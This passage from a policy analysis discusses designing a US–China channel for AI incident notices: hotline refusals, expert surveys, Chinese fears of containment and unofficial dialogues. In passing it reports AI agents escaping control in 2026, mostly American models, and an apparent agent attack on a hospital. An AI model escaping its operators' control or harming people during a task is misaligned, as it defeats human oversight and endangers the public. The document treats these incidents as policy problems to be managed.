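China's record of refusing calls is the most serious objection to any design that depends on the two sides talking. Ruhl argues that this is a reason to work harder to make hotline use a habit. Godek and Elmgren note that the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) has endured, and Elmgren and Koh expect civilian agencies to be less exposed to political shocks than armed forces.

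The evidence that a civilian host protects a channel from suspension is mixed. Kimmel notes that after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change along with the military ones. A civilian host may still help during an ordinary dispute.

Separating the notices from the meetings would probably help more. Both sides have to be willing to take part in a telephone call, but one side can send a written message as long as someone on the other side watches the mailbox. The agreement could state that notices continue when either side suspends the dialogue, and that acknowledging one does not imply any political concession. Beijing could then cancel a meeting in protest and still let a technician read about the agent in the hospital. Chinese leaders could order the technician not to open the message, but they would lose information about an attack on their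 own country, which is a greater loss than they would suffer by declining a call from an American general.

### Rivalry, and the Chinese fear of being slowed down

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. According to VOA, he argues that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to hold back. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

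Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for government talks on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals, so their ratings are weak evidence of what experts in general think. Still, the people who had negotiated with China were more pessimistic, which gives some support to McGuire's view.

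His argument is compatible with an incident channel, because the September agreement already includes one. The governments could name two offices and adopt a one-page form without agreeing on anything more ambitious.

Many in China have the opposite worry, that safety talks are a way to hold their country back. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and says Beijing may see proposals for joint limits as a covert attempt to contain it. The suspicion has some basis in what American officials say. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, quotes Bessent as saying the two sides could talk because "we are in the lead". He also wanted to put American values into AI practices and "roll those out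 to the world". The Fudan commentary treats chip exports as the most practical test of whether either side is sincere.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, and warns against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific contact.

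A channel for accidents can meet those terms more easily than limits on training can. It doesn't require China to stop building anything, and most of the escapes that became public in 2026 involved American models, so Washington would probably have had to send more of the early notices. Advance notice of large training runs, however, could reveal how many advanced chips a Chinese company had managed to obtain, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect that this was the purpose. The two governments should probably leave that part of Ruhl's proposal out of a first agreement.

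### What unofficial dialogues can do

Track II dialogues are talks between scholars, former officials and company staff who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held the best-known series on AI and security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had met 14 times and published three reports on terminology. Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries. Officials sometimes join such meetings, which are then called Track 1.5. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one held in Beijing in August 2026 that included Chinese agencies and Asia Society.

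The work on terminology is useful for incident notices because American and Chinese officials need to mean the same thing by "loss of control" before using it on a form. Members of both delegations can also use papers such as Sisson's, in *Steps toward AI governance*, to try out ideas that their governments are not ready to endorse. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss loss of control, and conclude that there was a basis for structured talks. Qi says such dialogues have had a tangible effect on policy. He may be right, but this is hard to check because governments rarely say who first suggested a sentence in an agreement.

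Xiao writes that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become harder, and that researchers need to be able to take part without worrying about their future travel or their employers. Company staff could bring first-hand experience of accidents, but an engineer who has just seen an AI agent escape would need the company's permission to discuss it with foreigners.

In an emergency, these scholars cannot order a company to hand over its logs or promise that nobody will retaliate. If an American professor called a colleague at Tsinghua about the hospital, the colleague could pass the message to a ministry, but officials there would have to work out whether the US government was behind the call. The scholars could be more useful advising their own governments. Asia Society notes that China's Foreign Ministry relies heavily on outside specialists for technical advice. A Tsinghua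 researcher who had spent years discussing test agents with Americans could tell the ministry that night whether the official notice was plausible.
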